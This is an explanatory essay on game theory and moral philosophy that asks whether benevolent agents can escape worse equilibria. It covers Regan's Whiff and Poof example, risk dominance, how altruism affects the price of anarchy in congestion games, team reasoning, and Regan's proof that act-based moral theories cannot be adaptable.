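# Whether benevolent agents need communication or commitment to escape a worse equilibrium

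## How can agents who want the same outcome get stuck in a worse one?

A coordination problem arises when several agents must each choose an action, the result depends on how their actions combine, and more than one combination would be stable once reached. Drivers face one when they settle which side of the road to use, and workers face one when they decide whether to join a strike. Some combinations can be better for everyone than others, yet a group may settle on a worse one and stay there.

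Coordination problems can lead to bad collective results even without selfishness, which people often blame because each person gains by leaving the work to others. These problems can trap even benevolent agents, meaning agents who rank outcomes by the total good of everyone and give their own good no more weight than anyone else's. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about what this implies for utilitarian ethics. Economists study the same problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Both ask whether reasoning, talking beforehand, or a binding commitment would let such agents escape.

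### Whiff and Poof

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. Neither agent can influence what the other does.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
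|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

In game theory, Whiff and Poof are the players, pushing and not pushing are their actions, and the numbers are the payoffs. Each cell holds a single number because both agents care about the value of the world as a whole. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) calls this a common-payoff game, meaning that in every outcome all players receive the same payoff. Such players have no conflicting interests, and "their sole challenge is to coordinate".

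If Whiff and Poof both push, the world is worth 10. Neither has a reason to change, because the value would drop to 0 if either one alone stopped pushing. If Whiff pushes and Poof does not, the world is worth 0, and either agent could improve it. Poof could raise the value to 10 by pushing, or Whiff could raise it to 6 by stopping. The same is true with their roles reversed.

In the remaining cell, neither agent pushes and the outcome is worth 6. Whiff would prefer 10, but reaching it requires both agents to switch to pushing at once, and Whiff controls only one button. If Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, the value falls from 6 to 0. Poof faces the same choice, so neither can improve the outcome alone.

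A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a better outcome by changing only its own action. If the players do not randomise, this game has two equilibria. In the best one both players push, and in the worse one neither does. Game theorists call this structure the Hi-Lo game, and Regan credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical example from 1965.

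The two cells worth 0 are a different kind of failure, miscoordination, in which the agents' actions don't fit together and are not an equilibrium. Miscoordination is the worse result here, but it is less stable because either agent can fix it alone by switching actions. If both switch at once, however, they get 0 again. In the simplest driving game, where keeping left and keeping right are equally good, miscoordination is the only possible failure. Whiff and Poof can also coordinate on the worse equilibrium, which gives them 4 units less than the better one.

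### Why nobody is tempted to cheat

In a common-payoff game, the best combination of actions is always an equilibrium. No player can raise the shared payoff by changing its own action alone, because no other combination has a higher payoff.

The proof assumes that a highest value exists, which is always true when the number of combinations is finite. But an equilibrium need not have the highest value, as the 6 in Regan's table shows.

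The prisoner's dilemma is different. In the version set out in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player one more unit whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, even though it has the highest total, 4.

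Give the same table to two benevolent agents and the dilemma disappears. They look only at the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating now adds one unit whatever the other agent does. (Agents who care about each other only in part need separate treatment.)

Regan proves by contradiction that agents who all maximise the same total cannot face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent had an action that was best for the total whatever the others did, but some other pattern of actions would produce a higher total. If the agents started from that other pattern and switched to their best actions one at a time, no switch could lower the total. The final pattern would then be at least as good as the one they started from, which contradicts the assumption.

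Critics of utilitarianism often claimed that people who each try to do the most good can together produce a worse outcome. Their stock case was a lawn. If nobody else walks on it, one person crossing does no harm and saves time, so each utilitarian ought to cross, but if everyone crosses, the lawn is ruined. Regan answers with two walkers, Charlotte and Emily. The untouched lawn is worth 10. One crossing does 3 units of damage, two crossings destroy the lawn, and each crossing saves the walker 4 units of trouble. The total is therefore 10 if neither crosses, 11 if one does and 8 if both do. When neither crosses, each would do good by crossing, but once Charlotte has crossed, Emily would lower the total from 11 to 8 by following. The critics had worked out what each walker should do if the other did not cross, and then assumed that both would do it. The equilibria are the two patterns in which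 exactly one person crosses, and both are best, though Charlotte and Emily still have to settle who crosses.

The problem for benevolent agents is which equilibrium they reach, since none of them would want to leave the best one once they were there.

### What act-utilitarianism does and does not guarantee

Regan's target was act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. He asked whether a group will do as well as it can if all its members meet this standard. He distinguished two properties a moral theory might have.

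An agent satisfies a theory by doing what it requires, whatever the agent believes or intends. A theory has PropAU if any agent who satisfies it, in any situation, produces the best consequences that agent can produce in that situation. The situation includes what the other agents are doing. A theory has PropCOP if, when all agents satisfy it in every situation, they together produce the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour could produce.

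Act-utilitarianism has PropAU more or less by definition, but it lacks PropCOP, as the case of Whiff and Poof shows. When neither pushes, each has done the best thing available given what the other did. Neither has done anything wrong by the act-utilitarian standard, yet the world is worth 6 when it could have been worth 10. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" because one cannot infer how well things turned out from the fact that everyone satisfies it.

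The best pattern of actions is always an equilibrium, so universal act-utilitarianism is necessary for the best outcome, but it is not sufficient. Regan thought both sides of the older debate had failed to distinguish these two conditions. Critics wrongly supposed that universal act-utilitarianism could make the best outcome impossible, while defenders were wrong to suppose that it guaranteed that outcome.

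Most people who look at the table feel that two sensible agents would obviously push, and Regan does not deny it. He replies that if pushing is obvious, something other than the act-utilitarian principle makes it so, because the agents satisfy that principle equally well if neither pushes. His result concerns what the theory guarantees and leaves open how often real agents would end up at 6. Regan went on to propose a replacement for the theory.

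### Doubt, talk and commitment

Whether Whiff should push depends on how likely Poof is to push. If that probability is p, pushing is worth 10p on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so pushing is better whenever p is above 3/8. At even odds, pushing is worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3, so Whiff should push even if Poof is somewhat more likely not to. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action remains the better choice under greater doubt about the other player. Here that is the equilibrium where both push, which is also the best one.

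When the players' payoffs differ, the equilibrium they both prefer can differ from the risk-dominant one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of two generals who choose between war and peace. Mutual peace is worth 4 to each and mutual war 2 to each. A general who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3, and the neighbour gets 0. Both peace and war are equilibria, and both generals prefer peace. But if each thinks the other is equally likely to choose war or peace, war is worth 2.5 on average and peace only 2, so war is risk-dominant. Peace is the better choice only for a general who is more than two-thirds confident that the other will also choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that rational players with no uncertainty about each other would most plausibly choose peace, a view that some game theorists reject. He also thought that a little nervousness could destroy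 that peace. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is afraid enough to shoot first.

Theorists care about common knowledge because of such fears about other agents' fears. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Whiff and Poof might both have read the payoff table, but if Whiff is unsure whether Poof has read it, Whiff has a reason to hesitate. If Poof suspects that Whiff is unsure, Poof also has a reason to hesitate.

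Assuming that the other agent is equally likely to push or not push does not reliably solve the problem. Regan changes one number in the original table, so that the outcome is worth 5 when Whiff pushes alone. Under even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so Whiff pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so Poof does not push. They miscoordinate and get an outcome worth 5, which is worse than either equilibrium.

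Agents can sometimes coordinate without any calculation because one option stands out. Schelling asked people to name a positive whole number, with a prize if they matched, and most of them chose 1. A Schelling point is an option that each player expects the others to pick because it stands out to all of them. If both matched outcomes in Regan's game were worth 10, a red light above one action might make it a Schelling point. In the actual game, the outcome worth 10 may stand out without such a signal.

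Suppose next that Whiff can call across to Poof, "I am going to push." If the call binds no one and leaves the payoffs unchanged, it is cheap talk. It may well change what Poof expects, but it does not remove the worse equilibrium. Regan argues that even an explicit agreement leaves that equilibrium in place, because each should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it. Talk helps less in the prisoner's dilemma. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that letting the players communicate first does not change the outcome, since defecting still gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does.

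An agent makes a binding commitment by observably removing or penalising some of its own later options. Whiff could tape the button down in full view of Poof. This would remove the bottom row of the table, leaving Poof to choose between 10 and 0, and the equilibrium worth 6 would no longer exist. The classic military example is a general who burns the bridges behind the army to show the enemy that the army will not retreat.

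### Ten agents and one project

Groups make the problem harder. Suppose ten benevolent agents can join a project that is worth 100 units if all of them join and nothing otherwise. Each agent who stays out produces 1 unit for certain by working alone, so the total is 10 if all ten stay out.

Everyone joining and everyone staying out are both equilibria. When all ten agents have joined, one agent leaving cuts the total from 100 to 1. When all ten are out, one agent joining alone gives up 1 unit for nothing, which cuts the total from 10 to 9. No split between joining and staying out is stable, because if even one agent is missing, anyone who has joined would do more good by leaving. The total is lowest, at 1, when nine agents join and one stays out.

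An agent who joins gives up 1 unit for a chance at 100, so joining is the better choice whenever the probability that all nine others will join is above 1 in 100. If each of the nine is as likely to join as not, independently of the rest, that probability is only 1 in 512, and staying out is better. Joining becomes the better choice only when each of them is more than about 60 per cent likely to join.

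Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* describes the same reversal. Treating others' choices as equally likely to go either way favours the better equilibrium when two agents play Hi-Lo, but the worse one when a great many people have to take part. Hayward imagines idealistic graduates who could win a valuable political reform if enough of them worked for it. An advisory organisation tells each of them, accurately, that reform is unlikely and that giving to charity is the surer way to do good. They all follow this advice, which is largely why reform stays unlikely.

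Regan discusses a society of 1,000 people under a dictator who would fall if 500 of them revolted at once, while any smaller revolt would end in executions. If nobody revolts, the dictator stays in power even though each person has done the best thing they could individually, since revolting alone would lead to executions.

So far the agents have been choosing for the first time. If the ten have already stayed out for years, the payoffs and equilibria are the same, but all the evidence each agent has about the other nine now suggests that they will stay out again. Regan raises this difficulty against the philosophers Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie, who had argued that utilitarians will end up keeping an agreement if it shifts their expectations even slightly. Regan replies that this may be right when the agents are evenly poised between two patterns. But suppose Whiff and Poof play twice,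 with no chance to talk before the first round, and neither pushes in that round. If they then agree to push in the second, each has some reason to expect the other to push, but nothing guarantees that the agreement will outweigh the precedent of the first round.

With ten agents, precedent can more easily outweigh a new agreement. Suppose the agreement raises each agent's estimate of the chance that any given colleague will join from 5 per cent to 55 per cent. If the colleagues decide independently, the chance that all nine join is still under 0.5 per cent, so a benevolent agent who believes those figures will stay out.

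## Does caring about others make such traps rarer?

Benevolence removes the prisoner's dilemma, but it can also create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have, as Kenneth Corts shows in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006). Suppose two students each decide whether to study for an exam. Each gets 2 if both study and 0 if neither does. If only one studies, that student gets 2 and the other gets −4, as might happen when a teacher grades on a curve. The first number in each cell below is the first student's payoff.

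| | Second student studies | Second student does not study |
|---|---|---|
| First student studies | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| First student does not study | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A selfish student studies no matter what the other does, because 2 is better than both −4 and 0. Selfish students therefore have only one equilibrium, in which both study, and it has the highest total, 4.

Benevolent students judge outcomes by the total payoff, which is 4 if both study, −2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Both studying is still an equilibrium. But when neither studies, a student who starts gains 2 while the other loses 4, so the total falls from 0 to −2. Each student therefore holds back out of concern for the other, which makes this outcome a second equilibrium.

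The worse equilibrium appears only when the students are fairly altruistic. Suppose each student values an outcome at their own payoff plus w times the other's, where w is the altruism weight, 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for a fully benevolent one. When neither studies, a student gains 2 − 4w by starting to study, which is positive as long as w is below 1/2. The worse equilibrium therefore appears once w reaches 1/2, when each student gives two-thirds of their concern to themselves and one-third to the other.

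The outcome with the highest total welfare is always an equilibrium among fully benevolent agents, but not necessarily among partial altruists. Corts shows that agents who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can reach lower total welfare than selfish agents even when they have no trouble coordinating.

An example with two relatives, Ann and Ben, shows how. Ben can save for old age or spend now, and Ann can promise to support him or not. Ann's payoff is listed first.

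| | Ben saves | Ben spends |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives support | 9, 13 | 2, 17 |
| Ann gives no support | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |

If both are selfish, Ann gives nothing and Ben saves, for a total of 20. If both have an altruism weight of 1/2, Ann supports Ben whether he saves or spends. If he saves, her support loses her 1 and gives him 3, which she counts as 1.5. If he spends, it loses her 8 and gives him 17, which she counts as 8.5. Since Ann will support him either way, Ben gains 4 by spending, and he counts the 7 she loses as only 3.5, so he spends. The only equilibrium therefore has a total of 19, which is lower than when both are selfish. Fully benevolent agents would reach 22, because Ben would count Ann's loss in full and save.

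### Counting equilibria

We can estimate how common worse equilibria are by filling payoff tables with random numbers and counting, which is more reliable than judging from hand-picked examples. Suppose two agents have two actions each, and every payoff comes independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties never occur. If the agents are selfish, 1 table in 8 has two equilibria. The agents agree about which is better in half of those tables, so 1 table in 16 has an equilibrium that is worse for both.

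Full benevolence raises the share of tables with a worse equilibrium from 1 in 16 to 1 in 3. Benevolent agents care only about the total payoff in each cell, so a cell is an equilibrium if its total is higher than those of the other cell in its row and the other cell in its column. This happens one time in three, so a table has 4/3 equilibria on average. Every table has either one or two equilibria, so a third of the tables must have two, one of them worse than the other.

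When two players share one random payoff table, the average number of equilibria grows with the number of actions. With n actions each, a given cell is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2n − 1), according to *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026). Ten actions each make 100 cells and about 5.3 equilibria on average, only one of which is the best. In *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) study partly shared interests with a model in which each cell gives both players the same payoff with probability p and unrelated payoffs otherwise. With ten actions each, the average number of equilibria rises linearly from 1 when p is 0 to 5.3 when p is 1.

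Adding agents has a much larger effect. Ten agents with two actions each can produce 1,024 combinations. If they are selfish and their payoffs are random, each agent has an even chance of having no reason to switch from a given combination, so on average only one of the 1,024 is an equilibrium. If they are benevolent, a combination is an equilibrium when its total payoff is higher than that of each of the ten combinations a single agent could reach by switching. The chance of this is 1 in 11, so there are about 93 equilibria on average.

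Partial altruism is enough to produce this growth. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, study random games in which each agent values its own payoff plus a share of everyone's total. The average number of equilibria stays near one for selfish agents, however many there are, but grows without limit as agents are added if they give any fixed positive weight to the total. It also grows without limit if the weight on each of the other agents' payoffs shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the group.

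Random tables lack the structure of real problems, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often real groups face a worse equilibrium. Having more equilibria also doesn't mean that benevolent agents do worse overall. Selfish agents may have a single equilibrium that is bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or no equilibrium at all unless they randomise. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* proves that if agents with a common payoff take turns choosing their best reply, the payoff rises at every step until they reach an equilibrium. Selfish agents with many actions and unrelated payoffs will usually cycle through the same choices instead, according to earlier work that Mimun and colleagues describe.

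In the smallest games, with two benevolent agents and two actions each, both equilibria are better than either miscoordinated outcome, so the worse equilibrium is always the second-best of the four outcomes.

### Two agents, two actions

A worse equilibrium matters less if agents have little reason to choose it. The two generals in the Royal Swedish Academy's example both preferred peace, but each had to be more than two-thirds confident of the other to choose it. (Their game is a stag hunt, the kind of game in which the game theorist Robert Aumann questioned the value of announcements.)

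Benevolent generals compare total payoffs, which are 8 for mutual peace, 4 for mutual war and 3 for an attack on a peaceful neighbour. Peace is then the better choice for a general who thinks there is more than a 1 in 6 chance that the other will choose it. At an altruism weight of w, the required probability is (2 − w)/(3 + 3w), which is below one half when w is above 1/5. Above that weight, peace is the risk-dominant equilibrium as well as the better one.

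Full benevolence has this effect in every two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria. An equilibrium is strict if any agent who switches actions alone makes the outcome worse. The standard test for risk dominance, from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, multiplies the two players' losses from switching away from an equilibrium while the other player stays. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

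Let H be the common payoff in the better equilibrium, L the payoff in the worse one, and x and y the payoffs in the two miscoordinated outcomes. Both equilibria are strict, so x and y are lower than L, which is lower than H. If one agent alone deviates from the better equilibrium, the payoff falls to x or y, depending on which agent deviates, so the product of the two losses is (H − x)(H − y). For the worse equilibrium, the product is (L − x)(L − y). All four factors are positive, and each factor in the first product is larger than its counterpart in the second, so the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant. For Whiff and Poof, the products are 100 and 36.

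*Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) gives a related result. If one changes the payoffs to make the players' interests harmonious enough, an outcome with the highest total payoff is always an equilibrium, and it becomes both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

Risk dominance multiplies the two agents' losses, so it doesn't guarantee that each agent would choose the better action at even odds. In Regan's altered table, where Whiff pushing alone is worth 5, the products are 50 for pushing and 6 for not pushing. Whiff should push if Poof has more than a 1 in 11 chance of pushing, but Poof should push only if Whiff's chance is above 6 in 11, which is why Poof held back when each assumed even odds.

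People don't always follow the theory either. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports that in a laboratory game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, only half the subjects chose the action belonging to the equilibrium that was both better and risk-dominant. The subjects weren't necessarily benevolent, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

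### Why the proof fails for larger groups

In the ten-agent project, an agent who joins gives up a certain 1 for a chance at 100. If each of the other nine joins independently with probability q, joining is worth 100q⁹. This equals 1, the break-even point, when q = (1/100)^(1/9), or about 0.60. Staying out is still the safer choice, even though everyone joining is ten times as good as everyone staying out.

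The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the size of the group.

| Number of agents | Break-even probability for each other agent | Value of joining at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.91 | less than 0.001 |

If each of the other agents is as likely to join as not, joining is the better choice only with seven agents or fewer. Each extra agent halves the chance that all the others join, so the project's value would have to double to keep it worth joining. With ten agents, it would have to be worth more than 512.

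These figures depend on the other agents deciding independently. If the other nine in a group of ten all made the same choice, and were equally likely to join or stay out, joining would be worth 50.

Caring about others makes the better equilibrium easier to reach here. Suppose the ten agents share the 100 units equally. A selfish agent would compare a chance of 10 units with a certain 1, and would need every other agent to be at least 77 per cent likely to join. A benevolent agent also counts the 90 units that go to the others, which lowers the requirement to 60 per cent. But even a benevolent agent should stay out if it has no idea what the others will do.

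### Traffic and shared bills

Computer scientists have studied how bad the worst equilibrium can get as players become more altruistic, mostly in congestion games. In these games, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource becomes slower as more players use it. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. A price of anarchy of 2 means that players could face twice as much total delay as necessary.

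When each resource's delay rises linearly with its number of users, the total delay at the worst equilibrium can be up to (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) times the minimum. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) established this limit, and *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) restates it using the same weight w as here. The limit is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for fully benevolent ones. Each figure describes the worst network for players of that kind, so altruism doesn't necessarily make a given network worse.

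Chen and colleagues give a network with three drivers that reaches the limit. The version for benevolent drivers has three main roads, where each driver's delay is twice the number of users, and three side streets, where it equals the number of users. Each driver has a short route of one main road and one side street, and no two short routes overlap. Each also has a long route, which uses the other two main roads and a different side street. If all three take their short routes, each has a delay of 3 and the total is 9. If all take their long routes, every main road carries two drivers, so each driver has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27.

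If one driver switches from the long route to the short one, that driver joins two others on a main road and one on a side street. The driver's delay falls from 9 to 8, but another driver's rises from 9 to 10. The total stays at 27, so a benevolent driver has no reason to switch. Selfish drivers on these roads would take their short routes whatever the others did, and would end up at 9. As with the two students, the worse equilibrium exists only because the players care about each other.

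The ratio can't go above 3 for fully benevolent drivers. Chen and colleagues show that one can treat every resource as having a delay equal to its number of users, so a road with x drivers has a total delay of x². One more driver adds 2x + 1 to the total, and one fewer saves 2x − 1. In an equilibrium, no driver can lower the total by switching alone to the route they would have in the best plan. Let y be the number of drivers on a road in that plan. Adding up the condition over all drivers gives

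Σ x(2x − 1) ≤ Σ y(2x + 1),

where both sums run over all roads. Rearranging gives

Σ x² ≤ Σ [y(2x + 1) + x − x²].

The left side is the total delay in the equilibrium. When x and y are whole numbers, the expression in brackets is never more than 3y², so the total is at most three times the minimum. The expression equals 3y² when y is 1 and x is 1 or 2, which are the numbers on the roads in the three-driver example.

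There is no such ceiling when agents share fixed costs. In another example from Chen and colleagues, n players choose between two facilities, and everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its cost. One facility costs 1 and the other costs n/(1 − w), but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to use the expensive one. With ten players, the expensive facility can cost 10 times as much as the cheap one if they are selfish, 20 times as much if w is 1/2, and 100 times as much if w is 0.9. If they are fully benevolent, there is no limit, because a player who switches alone adds the cost of the cheap facility to the total while the others still pay the full cost of the expensive one.

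*Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014), a longer version of this work, offers an explanation. A player who switches strategies affects many others, and altruists give more weight to those effects, so more outcomes are stable among altruists. The extra stable outcomes can include both better and worse ones. In linear congestion games, the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the minimum, and this limit falls from 2 to 1 as the level of altruism, w, rises from 0 to 1.

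Altruism also improves the worst equilibrium in some games. When each player picks one resource from the same list and delays are linear, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + w), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. If one resource is too crowded, a single benevolent player can lower the total delay by moving to another, so players can fix the overcrowding one move at a time, unlike the three drivers, who had to change routes together. Chen and colleagues find a similar improvement when there are so many drivers that none noticeably affects delays, provided that all are equally altruistic.

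When only some of the traffic on a road network is altruistic, congestion can be worse than if everyone were selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows this for networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, where some of the traffic is completely altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest is selfish, such as human commuters. The potential harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as that share approaches zero or one. Altruists can still reduce congestion on such networks, and *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives the conditions under which they are guaranteed to do so.

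## Can agents reach the best equilibrium by reasoning alone?

So far, the case for aiming at the better equilibrium has depended on how likely the other agent is to do the same. Suppose instead that two benevolent agents, A and B, cannot communicate but have common knowledge that they are both rational and benevolent. Hayward gives them a Hi-Lo game with these payoffs.

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
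|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 20 | 0 |
| A chooses 2 | 0 | 10 |

Choosing 1 looks as obvious as pushing did for Whiff and Poof, but it is hard to say why. In standard game theory, a rational player chooses a best reply, the action that does best given what the player expects the others to do. A's best reply is 1 only if A thinks B is at least one-third likely to choose 1, so A needs to predict B. But B is also trying to predict A, and A can't tell what B will expect without first knowing what A will do. Best-reply reasoning allows both to choose 2, each expecting the other to do so.

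Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that the two players' payoffs are already equal in every cell, so changing how much they care about each other doesn't solve the problem.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it was clear that agents can reach the best equilibrium by reasoning alone. In a passage Regan quotes, Mackie says that rational people of goodwill who understand the situation and each other will act "as if their choices were concerted". Regan agrees that the agents have no conflict, but replies that this doesn't explain how they coordinate. Mackie never uses the act-utilitarian principle in his argument, and he overlooks the second equilibrium. Regan was an act-utilitarian when he began his book and understood why the theory feels like common sense, but he came to think its defenders had assumed this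 without proving it.

Regan also considers a cleverer argument, in which A knows that B will do whatever act-utilitarianism requires. That means matching A's choice, which yields 20 if both choose 1 and 10 if both choose 2, so A should choose 1. Regan objects that A has no influence over B. A can know that B will in fact do the right thing without knowing that B would match any choice A made. If both agents could reason this way, each one's choice would have to determine the other's, which Regan finds paradoxical.

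### Treating the other agent as a coin toss

A could avoid predicting B's reasoning by treating B's choice as a coin toss. As with Whiff and Poof, aiming for the better equilibrium has the higher expected value at even odds, so A chooses 1. B reasons the same way, so they get 20.

Gold and Colman call this argument fallacious. If it were sound, B would follow it too and would be certain to choose 1, which contradicts the assumption that B is equally likely to choose either. So A can't keep that assumption after working out how B reasons. In Hi-Lo this barely weakens the case for choosing 1, because the corrected belief gives A an even stronger reason to choose it.

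More seriously, the same rule can lead a large group to the worse equilibrium. Hayward's example, which he calls the Altruist's Dilemma, is the idealistic graduates who choose between political reform and charity.

Hayward gives no figures, and the result depends on how many people the reform needs. Suppose there are 100 graduates, each of whom can do 1 unit of good through charity, and the reform is worth 1,000 units, ten times as much as all their charity combined. Suppose also that each graduate expects each of the others to be equally likely to join the campaign or not. Joining makes a difference only if the campaign is exactly one person short. If the reform needs 60 people, the chance of this is about 1 in 77, so joining is worth about 13 units and every graduate should join. If it needs 80 people, the chance is about 1 in 1.5 billion, and every graduate should choose charity.

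### Gauthier's principle of coordination

In *Coordination*, Gauthier (1975) proposed that when a situation has a single best equilibrium, each rational person should do their part in it. A and B would then both choose 1. Gauthier warned against applying this principle in stages, by fixing one person's action and looking for the best equilibrium among the other people, since this could pick out different actions. This problem doesn't arise in a common-payoff game, because the best outcome is still the best available after one person has done their part.

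Many situations have several equally good equilibria. In Gauthier's example, two people have agreed to meet off the train that reaches London from Leicester at 12.05, and realise too late that two trains arrive at that time, at different stations. In Sugden's version, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, meeting is worth 5 and failing to meet is worth 0. One railway runs a more frequent service, so its station might stand out to both people.

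Gauthier redescribed the options to avoid adding a separate principle that people should choose whatever stands out, which might conflict with doing the most good. In his version, each person can seek the outcome that stands out, or ignore it and pick a station at random. If both seek it, they meet and get 5. If either ignores it, they meet half the time and get 2.5 on average. The redescribed game has a single best equilibrium, so the principle of choosing the best equilibrium applies again.

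Gauthier thought this principle was compatible with ordinary individual rationality. But someone who maximises good results has a reason to do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs, and the principle supports that expectation only if the others already accept it. Mackie had briefly sketched the same type of argument, as Gauthier noted, and Regan's reply to Mackie also applies to Gauthier's version. Harsanyi and Selten, the game theorists who defined risk dominance, added a similar principle to their theory as an extra assumption. Gold and Colman report that Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary workaround, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

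### Asking what "we" should do

Sugden imagines a football coach preparing two players for a moment when one must pass and the other must run, with no time to communicate. Their chance of scoring is 10 per cent if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and zero if they go different ways. The coach tells them both to go right. The first player objects that going right is a good move only if the second player does the same, and that the coach has given the second player no better reason to go right than he gave the first.

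The coach is telling the players what they should do together, while the first player is asking what one person should do given what the other is likely to do. According to Sugden, the legal philosopher David Hodgson was the first to notice what is odd about Hi-Lo, and he saw that an act-utilitarian can ask only the player's question.

Michael Bacharach, Sugden and Gold developed the coach's approach into a theory called team reasoning. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "What do we want?" and looks for the outcome that is best for the group. If exactly one outcome is best, the player works out their own part in it and does it. In Hi-Lo, that means choosing 1. The player can identify this action without first predicting what the other player will do, which avoids the circle of predictions. Gold and Colman stress that the theory changes who is choosing, from an individual to a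 group, as well as what the chooser values.

The players still need some assurance about each other, and Gold and Colman assume common knowledge that both are team reasoners. A team reasoner whose partner chooses 2 gets 0. If the partner chooses 1 only when team reasoning, then team reasoning gives a higher expected payoff in Hi-Lo when the probability that the partner also uses it is more than one-third.

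Bacharach allowed for players who are unsure whether others will reason as a team. He thought whether people see themselves as part of a group is a matter of psychology, so a player couldn't deduce it from the payoffs. Some theorists have hoped to show that rationality requires people to identify with a group. Gold and Colman think this probably can't be shown, and consider it more promising to argue that morality requires group identification.

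### Hayward's higher-order problem

Benevolent agents already accept the demands of morality, but Hayward argues that they face the same coordination problem again when they decide how to reason. Henry, one of the graduates in the Altruist's Dilemma, sees that if the graduates all reasoned as a team, they would choose politics and win the reform. But if he reasons this way and too few of the others do, he will waste effort that could have gone to charity.

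If each graduate adopts team reasoning only after predicting that the others will, nobody has a basis for the prediction, and they all choose charity. If they instead use team reasoning to decide how to reason, they all adopt it and choose politics. Either way, they settle on the method they started with, and which method does more good depends on which one the other graduates use.

Hayward argues that the advisory organisation could not settle the matter by telling everyone to choose politics. The graduates are ideally rational, so they would follow the advice only if they could see that it was correct, in which case they could have worked it out for themselves. Advice can help when two options are equally good, because it makes one stand out. But if individual reasoning already favours charity, there is no tie to break. This argument is less convincing if the advice is public and some graduates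 are known to follow such advice, because it would then change what each graduate can expect of the others.

Hayward concludes that there are two legitimate kinds of moral reason, one for individuals responding to what they predict others will do and one for people acting as a team, and that the two can conflict. Hayward's practical solution is for people to become "default cooperators", who join in out of habits such as solidarity instead of recalculating each time. Once others can predict this, both kinds of reason favour joining in. Hayward also suggests laws that punish people for deviating, but that solution would not rely on reasoning alone.

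### Why rules about acts are not enough

Regan looked for a moral theory that would work however many people followed it. He calls a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, whoever they are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. Act-utilitarianism fails this test because A and B both satisfy it when they choose 2. A theory that required everyone to choose 1 would also fail, because an agent who followed it while the other chose 2 would get 0 when 10 was available.

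He then proves that no theory can be adaptable if it specifies only which acts agents should do. The proof works in any Hi-Lo game.

1. Suppose that such a theory is adaptable, and that B chooses 2.
2. The theory must permit A at least one act. It can't permit 1, because anyone who satisfies an adaptable theory does the most good possible given what the other agent does, and A would do more good by choosing 2. So A satisfies the theory by choosing 2.
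3. By the same argument, B satisfies the theory by choosing 2 when A chooses 2.
4. If both choose 2, then both satisfy the theory. But they get 10 when they could have had 20 together, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

Step 2 relies on the earlier result that the best pattern of actions is always an equilibrium. Regan finds the same difficulty in voting, paying taxes and keeping agreements. Giving the agents a perfect method for finding the act that a theory requires doesn't help, because both could apply it correctly and still choose 2.

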